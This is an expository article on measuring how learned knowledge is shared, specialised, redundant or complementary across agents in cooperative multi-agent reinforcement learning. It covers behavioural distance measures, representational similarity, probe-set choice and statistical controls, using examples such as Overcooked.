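# How knowledge is distributed across trained agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

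## What a trained team is and where its knowledge can sit

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. In the cooperative case, they also receive the same reward, so they succeed or fail as a team. The agents act through neural networks, and training adjusts their weights until the team does well.

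A single network holds everything it learned in training. In a team, each agent may have learned the whole task, the agents may have divided it between them, or what they learned may work only when they act together. The team's score does not distinguish these cases, and most methods for doing so come from research on single networks.

### Two cooks and a formal model

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a common test task, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work. At every step a cook can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with the tile in front of it. If both cooks try to step onto the same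 tile, neither moves, as *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains. So the effect of one cook's action depends on what the other does at the same moment.

The standard formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, builds it from nine ingredients:

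| Symbol | Meaning | In Overcooked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | the set of agents | the two cooks |
| S | the possible states of the environment, with a starting distribution | where the cooks stand, what they hold, what each pot contains |
| A_i | the actions open to agent i; a joint action **a** has one from each agent | six per cook, so 36 joint actions |
| T(s, **a**, s′) | the probability that **a** in state s leads to state s′ | includes the rule about colliding cooks |
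| R(s, **a**) | the single reward for the whole team | 20 for a delivery |
| Ω_i | the observations that agent i can receive | a cook's view of the kitchen |
| O(**o**, **a**, s′) | the probability of the joint observation **o** after **a** has led to s′ | in the original game, each cook sees everything |
| H | the horizon, the number of steps in an episode | the length of the shift |
| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t | often 1 when the shift has a fixed length |

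An agent's policy, π_i(a_i | h_i), gives the probability that it takes action a_i after the history h_i of its own observations and actions. Many implementations use only the latest observation. The return is the team's total reward in an episode, with later rewards discounted if γ is below 1. A random seed fixes the initial weights and the later random choices in training, so two seeds give two separately trained teams. These teams may learn different conventions for the same kitchen, so a finding about one team needs to be checked on others.

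The joint policy is the product of the individual policies: π(**a** | **h**) = π_1(a_1 | h_1) × … × π_n(a_n | h_n). Once the team is acting, it can store what it has learned only in the agents. The return does not factor this way, because T and R both depend on the joint action. This mismatch causes most of the difficulty in locating a team's knowledge.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) classes the original Overcooked as fully observable, unlike its successor, Overcooked V2, which hides some information from each cook. Amato points out that when every agent sees the full state, a plan for the whole team can be trivially split into individual policies. Each cook in the original game could therefore hold the complete plan for both and perform its own part. The task doesn't force the cooks to divide what they know, and only examining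 the trained networks can show whether they did.

### How the agents learn

In independent training, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning procedure may use information that the agents will not have later, such as the full state or the actions of others, but each trained agent acts only on its own history. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this second scheme as dominant in cooperative MARL.

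Four algorithms recur in the literature. Two of them extend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates a policy in small, clipped steps using a critic, a second network that estimates future return.

- Independent PPO (IPPO) uses critics that see only an agent's local history.
- Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a centralised critic, which sees information from the whole team.
- Value decomposition networks (VDN) learn a score Q_i(h_i, a_i) for each agent's actions and fit the sum of those scores to the team's return.
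- QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing network that never falls when an individual score rises, so each agent's own best action is also its part of the best joint action.

The boundary between the two schemes is loose. IPPO often runs with one network for all agents, and Amato counts that as centralised training.

Critics and mixing networks are not used after training, so the team loses whatever they learned about how the agents fit together unless the policies learned it too. Amato also warns that a VDN score is a utility, which need not estimate any particular return. If we add 5 to all of one cook's scores and subtract 5 from all of the other's, the two sets of scores look quite different, but their sum and every choice stay the same. Comparing agents by their raw Q-values can therefore be misleading.

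### Where the weights are

A designer can give every agent its own network. Tessera and colleagues did this in all their experiments to keep the side effects of shared weights out of their measurements. With separate networks, two agents can have the same knowledge only if each learned it.

Alternatively, all agents can act through one network, which usually learns faster because it trains on every agent's experience. Such agents respond identically to identical inputs, but they can still behave differently in an episode because their inputs usually differ. Two cooks, for example, rarely stand in the same place. Many designs also add an agent ID to the input so that the network can treat each agent differently.

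Between these lies a shared base with private parts. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, write each agent's policy as

π_i(o) = π_h(o) + (SND_des / SND_now) · π_h,i(o)

Here π_h is the component that all agents share, and π_h,i is agent i's private deviation from it. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average difference in behaviour over all pairs of agents. The fraction rescales the private deviations so that the team's SND equals the designer's target, SND_des.

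Bettini and colleagues tested the three arrangements on simulated five-a-side soccer. In the version without kicking, teams with identical policies reached an average score of 0.75, where 1 means scoring in every match, and teams with controlled diversity came close to 1. In the harder version with kicking, agents with unconstrained diversity failed to solve the task. Bettini and colleagues suggest that the shared component carries low-level skills such as dribbling, while the private deviations carry strategy. That is plausible, but their soccer evidence consists of scores and behaviour from three seeds, which do not directly show what each component encodes.

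### Weights, representations and behaviour

Researchers can compare two agents by their weights, by their representations (the activations of a chosen layer on a given set of inputs) or by their behaviour (the action probabilities they produce for the same observations). Agreement at one level is weaker evidence of agreement at the others than it seems.

Two cooks can have different weights and still behave identically on every input. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weight matrices but not the function the network computes. Two cooks can also share a single network and do different jobs, with one going to the onions and the other to the dishes, because their inputs differ.

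Representations can vary in a similar way. Researchers often compare them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that measures how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks can have one form of exact agreement without having a high raw linear CKA score, because scaling or duplicating units changes how heavily features are weighted in a representation, which changes the score. CKA also measures similarity only on the sampled inputs.

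Two networks can also encode similar content but use it differently. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks learned various geometric tasks about cities. For every task but one, a linear probe (a linear model that predicts a chosen variable from the activations) eventually recovered the cities' coordinates almost perfectly. Those networks computed different answers from the same coordinates. Likewise, two cooks might both encode how full the pot is while only one ever acts on it.

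The levels are related. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that pairs of language models with higher CKA reached better cooperative outcomes. The regression coefficients were positive for every dataset and variant of the score, ranging from 0.14 to 0.38. But this is an association found in language models, and the other two results concern networks that never trained as a team.

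### Four kinds of knowledge

Here, an agent "knows" a fact in the modest sense that its behaviour depends appropriately on the fact, or that someone can read the fact from its activations. The fact may be about the task (a soup takes three onions) or about a teammate. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) queries an Overcooked agent for its predicted next state and infers from it which move the agent expects its partner to make.

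Shared knowledge is knowledge that more than one agent holds. Researchers can test for it by putting the agents in the same situation, such as holding an onion beside a pot that needs one more, and checking whether each responds correctly or whether the same variable can be read from each.

Specialised knowledge shows up as a stable difference in how agents behave under the same test. In the soccer experiments of Bettini and colleagues, one player became a goalkeeper, staying in its own goal area and intercepting attacks. When the researchers evaluated its policy from each teammate's position, it still tended to head for its own goal. This is better evidence of specialisation than the goalkeeping alone, which could have resulted from where the player stood. Its behavioural distance from every other player was also large.

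Knowledge is redundant when the team retains it after losing one agent that holds it. Removing or disabling that agent tests this: the knowledge is redundant if the team can still do the task that relies on it. Shared knowledge is not always redundant. Suppose two cooks work on opposite sides of a counter, one with the onions and the other with the pot. Both may know how to fetch onions and fill a pot, but neither can make soup alone.

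Complementary knowledge is useful only when two or more agents each supply a part. Speaker-Listener, one of the tasks that Tessera and colleagues studied, is a clear example. A stationary speaker sees the goal, and a mobile listener learns about it only through a narrow message channel. Encoding the goal achieves nothing if the listener cannot interpret the messages. The sign of complementary knowledge is that neither part raises the return without the other, but the two together do.

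Tessera and colleagues also measured how much one agent's history helps predict a second agent's action, beyond what the second agent's own history and observation already predict. The gain exceeded a shuffled baseline in 9 of 11 layouts of Overcooked V2 and in only 1 of 5 layouts of the original. Yet in all five original layouts, the cooks' simultaneous actions depended on each other beyond what their observations explained. If cooks in the original game hold complementary knowledge, it probably consists less of private information than of conventions, such as who gives way in a corridor. Tessera and colleagues stress that the measure detects dependence and does not establish cause.

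Each label describes a piece of knowledge, so one team can have all four kinds. For example, two cooks may have redundant knowledge of how to load onions and complementary knowledge of how to use the corridor.

### How much anyone has looked

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in this field. They argue in this position paper for examining trained networks directly instead of building simpler, readable ones, and they propose uses for this approach without testing them.

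Two of the proposals concern where knowledge sits. The first, team identification, groups agents with similar roles or policies. To find the groups, Poupart and colleagues suggest factorising the positive weights of a QMIX mixing network or using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more readable features. The second, agent contribution, measures how much each agent adds to the result. The usual measure is the Shapley value, which is the average change in return when an agent joins the team, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join. Since this takes a lot of computation, they suggest adapting layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through a network.

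An agent's contribution is different from its knowledge. If either cook alone can earn the full return of 1, each has a Shapley value of ½. Each also has a Shapley value of ½ if neither earns anything alone but together they earn 1. Shapley values therefore don't distinguish perfect redundancy from perfect complementarity. *MACIE* (2025) sensibly supplements them with a synergy index meant to separate collective effects from individual ones. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) identifies teams, picking out pairs of agents that concentrate fire on the same enemy in a combat game. It also compares agents by the similarity of their Q-values on the same observation, and the earlier caution about raw scores applies to that comparison.

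"Anecdotal" is out of date in 2026 as a description of the volume of work. The survey *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence* has enough material to sort explanations of cooperative teams into several levels, although it notes the lack of a unified framework. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, generate summaries of what decentralised teams do and answers to users' questions about them. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, build readable concepts into the agents, arguing that explanations after the fact are approximate and may be wrong. Poupart and colleagues argue against building concepts in this way.

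*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) states that explainability research in multi-agent settings "remains limited" and that most methods explain the decisions of individual agents. Its method extracts a readable script of joint actions from a trained team. Agents that followed the script won 93.2% of their games, compared with 93.7% for the original policies. The script describes what the team does well, but it would fit equally well whether each agent had learned the whole plan or only its own part. The 2025 judgement that research is thin still seems about right for the narrower question of which agent holds what knowledge.

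## Choosing the inputs and controls for a comparison

To find out which agent holds what knowledge, a researcher must first choose a fixed set of observations, called the probe set, for comparing the agents. Each agent processes the probe set, and the researcher scores how similar the resulting activations or action probabilities are. A different probe set can give a different score for the same two agents.

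The formula for behavioural distance shows why. Bettini and colleagues compute the distance between agents i and j over a probe set O as

d(π_i, π_j) = (1/|O|) · Σ_{o ∈ O} W₂(π_i(o), π_j(o))

where W₂, the Wasserstein distance, is the cost of turning one action distribution into the other by moving probability. Suppose two cooks act identically unless they are holding a dish, in which case their distance is 1. If 5% of the probe observations involve a dish, d is 0.05. If half of them do, d is 0.5.

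No sample of observations is neutral, because agents' actions affect what they observe. A goalkeeper spends most of a match near its own goal, where a striker rarely goes. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) therefore compares policies by the states they reach. In its example, which has a doorway and some unreachable states, comparing actions was misleading. For a team, a similarity score is more useful when reported with the overlap between the agents' visited states, which indicates how much of the score depends on situations that only one agent has met.

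### Three ways to build a probe set

The simplest option is to record the team performing its task and pool all the agents' observations. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, take their comparison inputs from recorded episodes and warn that randomly sampled states may include ones the policies never saw in training. Each observation in a pooled set comes from a situation that at least one agent has encountered. Since all the agents process the same observations, any difference in output comes from the agents themselves.

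A striker given the goalkeeper's observations may do little more than guess. If the two agents respond differently to those observations, they would act differently in goal, but the striker may have learned nothing about goalkeeping. It helps to label each observation with the agent that recorded it and to report a separate score for each agent's observations. If two cooks agree on the onion cook's observations but not on the dish cook's, they probably share knowledge of the onion work but not of the dish work.

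A second option is to give each agent its own observations from the same time steps, so that each row of the comparison is one moment in the episode. This can show whether two agents track the same events, for example whether both representations change when the soup is ready, but not whether they would respond alike to the same situation. Two copies of one network can score below 1 because their inputs differ, while overlapping views of the kitchen can give unrelated networks a high score.

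Researchers can also construct observations, such as a pair in which a cook holds an onion beside a pot that needs one more, with its partner on the left in one and on the right in the other. This is the best way to test a particular piece of knowledge, because researchers can include rare situations and vary one thing at a time. However, some of the combinations they construct may never occur in play, and the agents' responses to those mean little. Researchers can avoid the worst cases by setting the simulator only to states that legal moves can reach. The results also depend on which situations the researcher thought to include.

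### How much the choice changes the answer

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) measured CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. For every two datasets, it correlated the model pairs' scores on one with their scores on the other. The correlations averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So the ranking of pairs by similarity largely carried over between datasets, but the scores themselves did not, and they varied most for pairs with middling similarity. Results on some datasets, including medical images and aircraft, correlated poorly with those on almost all the others.

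Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech with an independent standard, the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. In their English analysis, trained models beat simple spectral features by 0.0545, but that gap differed by 0.146 on average between two random choices of five vowel categories. The number of categories made almost no difference to the average gap, but it did affect the rankings. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, the rank correlation between two random choices was 0.84 with 14 categories and only 0.31 with five. A comparison based on a handful of constructed kitchen scenes could therefore rank pairs of agents almost arbitrarily.

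Symmetry in the task can also make similarity scores misleading. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle, each responding most strongly to its own preferred direction. Rotating all four preferences together loses no information, since an adjusted linear readout still recovers every direction perfectly, but it changes how similar the responses to different directions are. With north, east, south and west as the only test directions, the overlap between neighbouring responses ranges from 0 to 0.5, depending on the rotation. Linear CKA between those two extremes is about 0.82, although the codes are equally good for any task that treats all directions alike. The paper notes that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect. Agents that navigate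 an open field could differ in this way, so their probe set should include many headings.

None of these experiments used trained teams. Still, comparisons between agents that visit different states seem likely to depend on the probe set at least as much as comparisons between image or speech models do. A claim that one pair of agents is more alike than another should therefore hold on more than one probe set.

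### When observations, memory or IDs differ

SND assumes that all agents have the same observation and action spaces. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this assumption by padding the observations of two agents into a common format. The researchers tested their distance measure on 15 agents in three colours, each of which had to reach the landmark of its own colour. Distances were below 1.1 between agents of the same colour and above 2.1 between agents of different colours. This pattern held when the researchers shuffled the observations so that the agents' formats differed.

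Missing information is harder to handle than shuffling. If one agent has a sensor that another lacks, padding gives the second agent's network an input it never learned to use. The alternative is to pick a set of environment states and show each agent its own view of each state. CKA still works in this case because it needs matching rows but not identical inputs. However, a difference may again come from the view rather than the agent.

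Some agents have recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, so their response to an observation depends on what came before. Each probe item therefore has to be a whole history. The researcher resets both agents' memories, replays the same recorded history to each and compares them at chosen steps. Copying one agent's memory into the other doesn't work if they trained separately, because their hidden units don't correspond. A replay also includes the results of actions that the agent being tested might not have taken, so it is better to use histories recorded by several agents than by one.

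Each agent should keep its own ID during the comparison. When two agents act through one fully shared network, any difference in their outputs on the same probe set comes from their IDs.

### How shared inputs make agents look alike

Agents in the same environment receive correlated inputs, which alone can make their representations similar. Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment*, separated this effect from that of working together in a study of 24 pairs of people. Each pair agreed on rules for sorting 16 images into four groups. The partners then sat back to back and sorted the images as they appeared, while EEG recorded their brain activity. For each moment after an image appeared, the researchers tabulated how much a person's response to each image differed from their response to every other. They then correlated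 the two partners' tables, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA).

Partners' brain activity was aligned from 45 milliseconds after an image appeared. To find out why, Moerel and colleagues randomly re-paired the participants 10,000 times, always matching people who had seen the images in the same order. From 45 to 180 milliseconds, real pairs were not significantly more aligned than random pairs, so the early alignment probably came from seeing the same image. Real pairs were more aligned only later, in three intervals between 185 and 425 milliseconds.

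Random partners had often chosen different sorting rules, so that later alignment could have come from the rules rather than the partnership. In an exploratory analysis of 16 pairs, the researchers compared real partners with people who had independently chosen the same rules, and found that real partners were still more aligned. They suggest that shared feedback and conversation during breaks gave each pair its own way of doing the task.

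Similarly, two cooks in one kitchen both see the pot fill and the soup finish, so their representations can change together even if neither has learned anything from the other. Without a comparison like the random pairs, a high score between their representations is hard to interpret.

### Four controls

The controls below are ordered by how much they remove of what teammates have in common. The first removes most of it, and the last removes only the teammates' joint training.

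A good first control is a set of untrained networks with the same architecture, run on the same probe set. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how high this baseline can be. In the first layer of an image network, two versions with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on new images scored only 0.95. The randomised versions scored so high because similar images produce similar activations in almost any network.

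Cui and colleagues correct for this by computing a matrix K⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs and subtracting the part of each network's similarity matrix K that K⁰ predicts. The corrected matrix is dK = K − αK⁰, with α fitted by least squares. After the correction, the randomised pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. If agents process their own observations, each needs its own K⁰. If an agent has learned to preserve part of the input's structure, the correction can also remove that learned structure.

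Untrained networks also provide a baseline for judging the size of a difference in scores. In the vowel study, untrained networks had a median score of 0.50, spectral features 0.85 and trained models 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The trained models' lead over the spectral features was about 9% of the distance from an untrained network to a perfect score. The baseline depends on preprocessing. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) attributes an earlier finding, that untrained networks matched the brain's primary visual area better than trained ones, to how the analyses normalised the data. Many agents rescale their observations using averages gathered in training. An untrained agent has no such averages, so the researcher should state which averages they gave it.

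The next comparison is between each agent and the agent with the same role in a team trained from another seed. If two goalkeepers from different teams are more alike than a goalkeeper and a striker from the same team, the role explains more of the similarity than the team does. Agent 1 in one team may do the job of agent 3 in another, so researchers have to match roles by behaviour, preferably using episodes that are not part of the comparison.

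Time-shuffled pairs are a control for probe sets in which each agent has its own observations. The researcher pairs one cook's activations at step 40 with its teammate's at step 40 of a different episode, so both cooks are at a similar stage of the work but aren't reacting to the same events. If the score hardly falls, it came from the general course of an episode rather than from tracking the same events. A complete shuffle would also remove the similarity that comes from being at the same stage, which could make moment-by-moment tracking look stronger than it is.

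The last control pairs the onion cook from one team with the dish cook from a separately trained team and runs both on the same probe set. It is the counterpart of the random pairs in the human study. The two agents have the same task, architecture and combination of roles as real teammates, but they never trained together. If real teammates are more similar than these pairs, that is evidence that they acquired something in joint training, provided that they did not also start from the same weights.

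### Agents that start from the same weights

Hu and colleagues gave every agent its own network but started all the networks from identical parameters. Before training, such agents have a CKA of 1 and a behavioural distance of 0. Training then moves them apart, but layers that barely change during training stay nearly the same across agents. Part of the agents' final similarity therefore comes from their shared starting parameters rather than from what they learned.

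The shared starting point could explain part of the closeness between agents of the same colour. It can't explain why agents of different colours ended up further apart, since all 15 agents shared it. The same caution applies to the fine-tuned network that Cui and colleagues compared with its original, because it began as a copy. In a later test they avoided the problem by training 50 networks from scratch.

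Starting teammates from the same weights also weakens two of the controls. Untrained teammates then score exactly 1, so they are useless as a baseline. Pairs from different teams differ from real teammates in their starting weights as well as their training. The simplest remedy is to initialise every agent separately. If the method needs a common start, the researcher can use the same starting weights in several teams and re-pair agents across those teams.

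### Thirty pairs but ten teams

Suppose a researcher trains three agents together and repeats the training with ten seeds. Each team has three pairs of agents, so there are 30 within-team pairs but only ten independent teams. The three pairs in a team overlap, since each agent belongs to two of them, and all three agents learned in the same run. If the agents settled on an unusual convention during that run, it can affect all three pairs' scores.

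If scores within a team have a correlation of r, the 30 scores carry about as much information as 30 / (1 + 2r) independent ones. That is 15 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 1. Treating them as 30 independent results would make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.7. The safe approach is to average the three scores in each team and analyse the ten averages. Another option is a mixed-effects regression, which can model the overlap between pairs that share a member. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* used one for 276 pairs drawn from 23 language models.

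Comparing across teams adds 405 pairs, 135 with the same role and 270 with different roles, but they all come from the same ten teams. To test whether real teammates are unusually similar, the researcher can keep the first-role agents in place, randomly reassign the second-role and third-role agents among the teams, and recalculate the average within-team similarity. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often chance produces an average as high as the real one. More reassignments or probe observations make the calculation more precise, but testing whether the result holds beyond these ten teams requires training more.

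## Comparing how the agents behave

It is useful to compare agents' behaviour before their activations and weights, because differences in behaviour give the later comparisons something to explain. If two cooks respond differently when a soup is ready, a researcher can look inside their networks for the cause. An internal difference may have no practical effect if the cooks respond alike in every situation they meet.

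Behavioural measures come in two types. A policy distance compares how agents respond to the same observation, while a usage measure compares what they do over an episode. The two can give different results, because cooks with identical policies can still do different jobs if their inputs differ.

### How to calculate SND

Take one observation and two agents that each choose a continuous action, such as how hard to push. Each policy outputs a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For two Gaussians, the Wasserstein distance W₂ (the cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other) has a closed form:

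W₂ = √((μ_i − μ_j)² + (σ_i − σ_j)²)

If the action has several independent dimensions, W₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all of them. When the standard deviations are equal, W₂ is the distance between the means.

Bettini and colleagues chose W₂ for SND over the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence because KL grows without limit as policies become more deterministic. For two Gaussians with means 1 apart, KL is 0.5 if both standard deviations are 1 and 50 if both are 0.1, whereas W₂ is 1 in both cases. W₂ also obeys the triangle inequality, so two agents that are each within 0.2 of a third are at most 0.4 apart.

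W₂ counts differences in randomness as well as in preference. Two agents with the same mean action but standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 are 0.9 apart. If the agents will always take their mean action once training ends, comparing only the means makes more sense.

Averaging W₂ over the probe set gives the behavioural distance d(i, j) for each pair of agents, and these distances form a matrix with zeros on its diagonal. SND is the average over the n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs:

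SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} d(i, j)

SND is in the same units as the actions and has no fixed maximum, so a score of 2 is hard to interpret unless you know the range of possible actions.

### Two different teams with the same score

Suppose each agent in a team of three chooses a one-dimensional action with a variance of 1, and its mean action is the same for every observation. The means are 0, 0 and 3 in team A, and 0, 1.5 and 3 in team B.

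| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between agents 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Distance between agents 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance between agents 2 and 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| SND | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of each agent's distances to the others | 3, 3, 6 | 4.5, 3, 4.5 |

Team A has two identical agents and one specialist, while team B has three different agents, yet both have an SND of 2. When three agents lie on a line, their pairwise distances always add up to twice the distance between the outer two, so the middle agent can move anywhere between them without changing the SND.

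In team A, agents 1 and 2 may be redundant, so the obvious next experiment is to remove one of them. Team B has no such pair. SND does not distinguish the two teams, so researchers should always read it together with the distance matrix. Bettini and colleagues also suggest calculating each agent's contribution to the team's diversity from its row of the matrix. In team A, the specialist contributes half of the total, as would any single outlier among identical teammates, however large the team.

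Switching to another summary score doesn't remove the problem. Hierarchic social entropy (HSE), an older measure from robotics, groups agents into clusters at every possible distance threshold and adds up the entropy of the groupings. It gives the two teams different scores, but which one scores higher depends on the clustering rule. Team A scores 2.75 under both rules tested here, while team B scores 2.38 if an agent can join a cluster by being close enough to any one member, and 3.75 if it has to be close to every member.

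Copies also affect how SND changes with team size. If n agents form c equal groups, with identical behaviour within each group and a distance of x between any two groups, then

SND = x · n(c − 1) / (c(n − 1))

Bettini and colleagues checked this in a navigation task with two goals, assigning half the team to each. SND was 1.49 with two agents and 0.81 with eight, close to the 0.85 that the formula predicts if x stays at 1.49. When every agent had its own goal, SND barely changed, from 1.51 with two agents to 1.43 with eight. A larger team may therefore have a lower SND because it has more copies, even if its distinct behaviours are as far apart as before.

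### Differences that the return does not show

In another version of the navigation task, four agents with separate networks had four, three, two or one goals between them. Every agent observed the positions of all the goals. All four setups reached the same reward, but SND fell as more agents shared a goal and was close to 0 when all four did. The matrices showed small distances between agents with the same goal and large distances between agents with different goals. Since the networks were separate, agents with the same goal had learned the same behaviour independently.

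In a simulation of flocking in wind, two agents had to fly north side by side or in line, keeping a fixed distance apart. One could shield the other from a headwind by flying in front. Bettini and colleagues trained them without wind for 100 iterations, with wind for 300, without it for 200 and then with it again. During the second calm period, the agents kept their shielding formation, so SND stayed higher than it had been before the wind. The reward didn't reveal this change because it had returned to its original level. When the wind came back, the agents achieved the maximum reward immediately. These results are averages over 11 seeds.

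SND can also miss differences in what agents do. In one task, two identical robots had to carry a bar with an off-centre load through a gap. Robots with separate networks and robots with one shared network both earned the maximum reward. The robots with a shared network necessarily had an SND of 0, but each could infer from the physical motion which end of the bar it was holding and act accordingly, so one policy covered both roles. When Bettini and colleagues added noise to the observations, the robots with separate networks performed better, plausibly because the noise hid the cue that robots with a shared network needed to choose a role.

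### MAPD: comparing different kinds of action

Wasserstein distances suit actions such as forces and velocities, but not actions such as "move left" and "interact", which have no natural order. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agents choosing from five numbered actions. Agent A always takes action 1, B action 4 and C action 5. Treating the numbers as positions makes the distance from A to B three times that from B to C, although the numbering is arbitrary. The Hellinger distance ignores the numbering and gives 1 for both pairs, but it also ignores any real similarity between actions.

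Their alternative, multi-agent policy distance (MAPD), compares learned representations of the agents' decisions. It has four steps:

1. An encoder network takes an observation and an agent's action distribution for it, and outputs a distribution over a set of latent variables, z.
2. A decoder takes a sample of z and the same observation, and tries to reconstruct the action distribution.
3. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the distribution of z close to a fixed Gaussian.
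4. The researcher calculates the distance between two agents' distributions of z for each observation and combines these distances over the probe set.

Because the method maps all the agents' decisions into the same latent space, it can in principle compare agents with different kinds of actions. However, the distances that Hu and colleagues report, from the task with coloured landmarks, all come from agents with the same actions, so they don't test this.

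Distances in the learned space may not be comparable across encoders, so it is best to measure all pairs with the same encoder and to check that their order stays the same when the encoder is retrained. Networks with different weights can compute the same policy, so Hu and colleagues are wrong to state that a distance of 0 implies identical network parameters. A distance of 0 doesn't guarantee identical policies either, because the encoder may discard differences between them.

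A customised version of MAPD measures differences in one chosen aspect of behaviour. Its decoder predicts a feature, such as the agent's distance from a landmark at the next step, instead of reconstructing the agent's actions. In their tendency to approach landmark 1, agents of different colours differed about three times as much as agents of the same colour. In their tendency to approach the landmark of their own colour, all the measured differences were below 0.01. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents differ in where they go but all head for their own landmark.

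The distinction between a shared rule and specialised destinations is useful, but the near-zero distances have another possible explanation. An agent moves only a little in one step, so the decoder might predict its next distance from the observation alone. Training would then not push the encoder to store anything about the agent's decision in z, and all the distances would be small regardless of behaviour. Adding agents that avoid their own landmark would show which explanation is right.

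### Comparing rules extracted from policies

A distance measures how much two agents differ but not what they do differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) address this by turning each policy into a short set of readable rules. The researcher first defines a vocabulary of features, such as what an agent is carrying and where the nearest shelf is. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the agent's actions in recorded episodes. One rule from a simulated warehouse amounts to "move forward if you are carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north".

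Veronese and colleagues compare these rule sets in two ways. For a given action, the syntactic distance is the proportion of rules that the two sets do not have in common:

syntactic distance = 1 − (rules in both sets) / (rules in either set)

The semantic distance applies the same formula to the actions the rules recommend in each situation, then averages the results over many situations. Suppose one cook's rule is "add an onion if the pot has room" and the other's is "add an onion if the pot holds fewer than three". The rules use different features, so their syntactic distance is 1. In a kitchen where every soup takes three onions, both rules always recommend the same action, so their semantic distance is 0.

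In the warehouse, where two agents worked together to deliver shelves, the syntactic distance did not fall significantly during training, but the semantic distance fell for every action except turning right. The agents' rules thus came to prescribe more similar actions, although they did not become more similar in form.

In the other task, Simple Adversary, two "good" agents tried to stay close to a goal landmark and keep one opponent away from it. Averaged over five seeds, the semantic distance between the two good agents was nearly as large as that between a good agent and the opponent. Veronese and colleagues suggest that the good agents learned complementary strategies, such as covering different landmarks. If so, a shared goal is weak evidence that two agents have learned the same behaviour.

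That explanation is plausible, but errors in extracting the rules could also contribute to the distance. Veronese and colleagues measure how often the rules recommend the action the agent took. In the warehouse this peaked at almost 30%, so the rules missed most of the agents' decisions, although they fitted better in Simple Adversary. A simple control would be to extract rules twice from the same agent, using different episodes, and measure the distance between the two sets. The distance between teammates is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

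### Policy entropy and other diagnostics

Two agents can have a small policy distance because they have learned the same behaviour or because neither has learned much. Policy entropy helps to separate these cases. It measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(π_i) = −Σ_a π_i(a | o) log π_i(a | o)

With six actions, entropy ranges from 0, when the agent always takes the same action, to about 1.79, when it chooses at random. A small distance between two low-entropy policies is much better evidence of shared behaviour than the same distance between two nearly random ones.

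*On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tracks entropy and two other quantities. Agent update divergence is the KL divergence between an agent's policy before and after an update, which shows how fast the policy is changing. Task switching measures how often each agent takes each action during evaluation. The paper's formula for task switching applies a softmax to the raw counts, which would turn 30 uses of one action and 25 of another into shares of 99% and 1%, so plain proportions are safer.

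Khlifi and colleagues used these diagnostics to examine why MAPPO did worse in a foraging game than MAA2C, a related algorithm without PPO's clipped updates. They argue that MAPPO settled too early on a poor policy. MAA2C earned higher returns across seven scenarios with ten seeds each, but the diagnostic curves come from one seed in one scenario, and the researchers did not vary the clipping to test their explanation. In a warehouse task, the successful agents relied heavily on one action that the unsuccessful Q-learning agents had not learned to exploit. The researchers take this as a sign that infrequent rewards were not the only obstacle.

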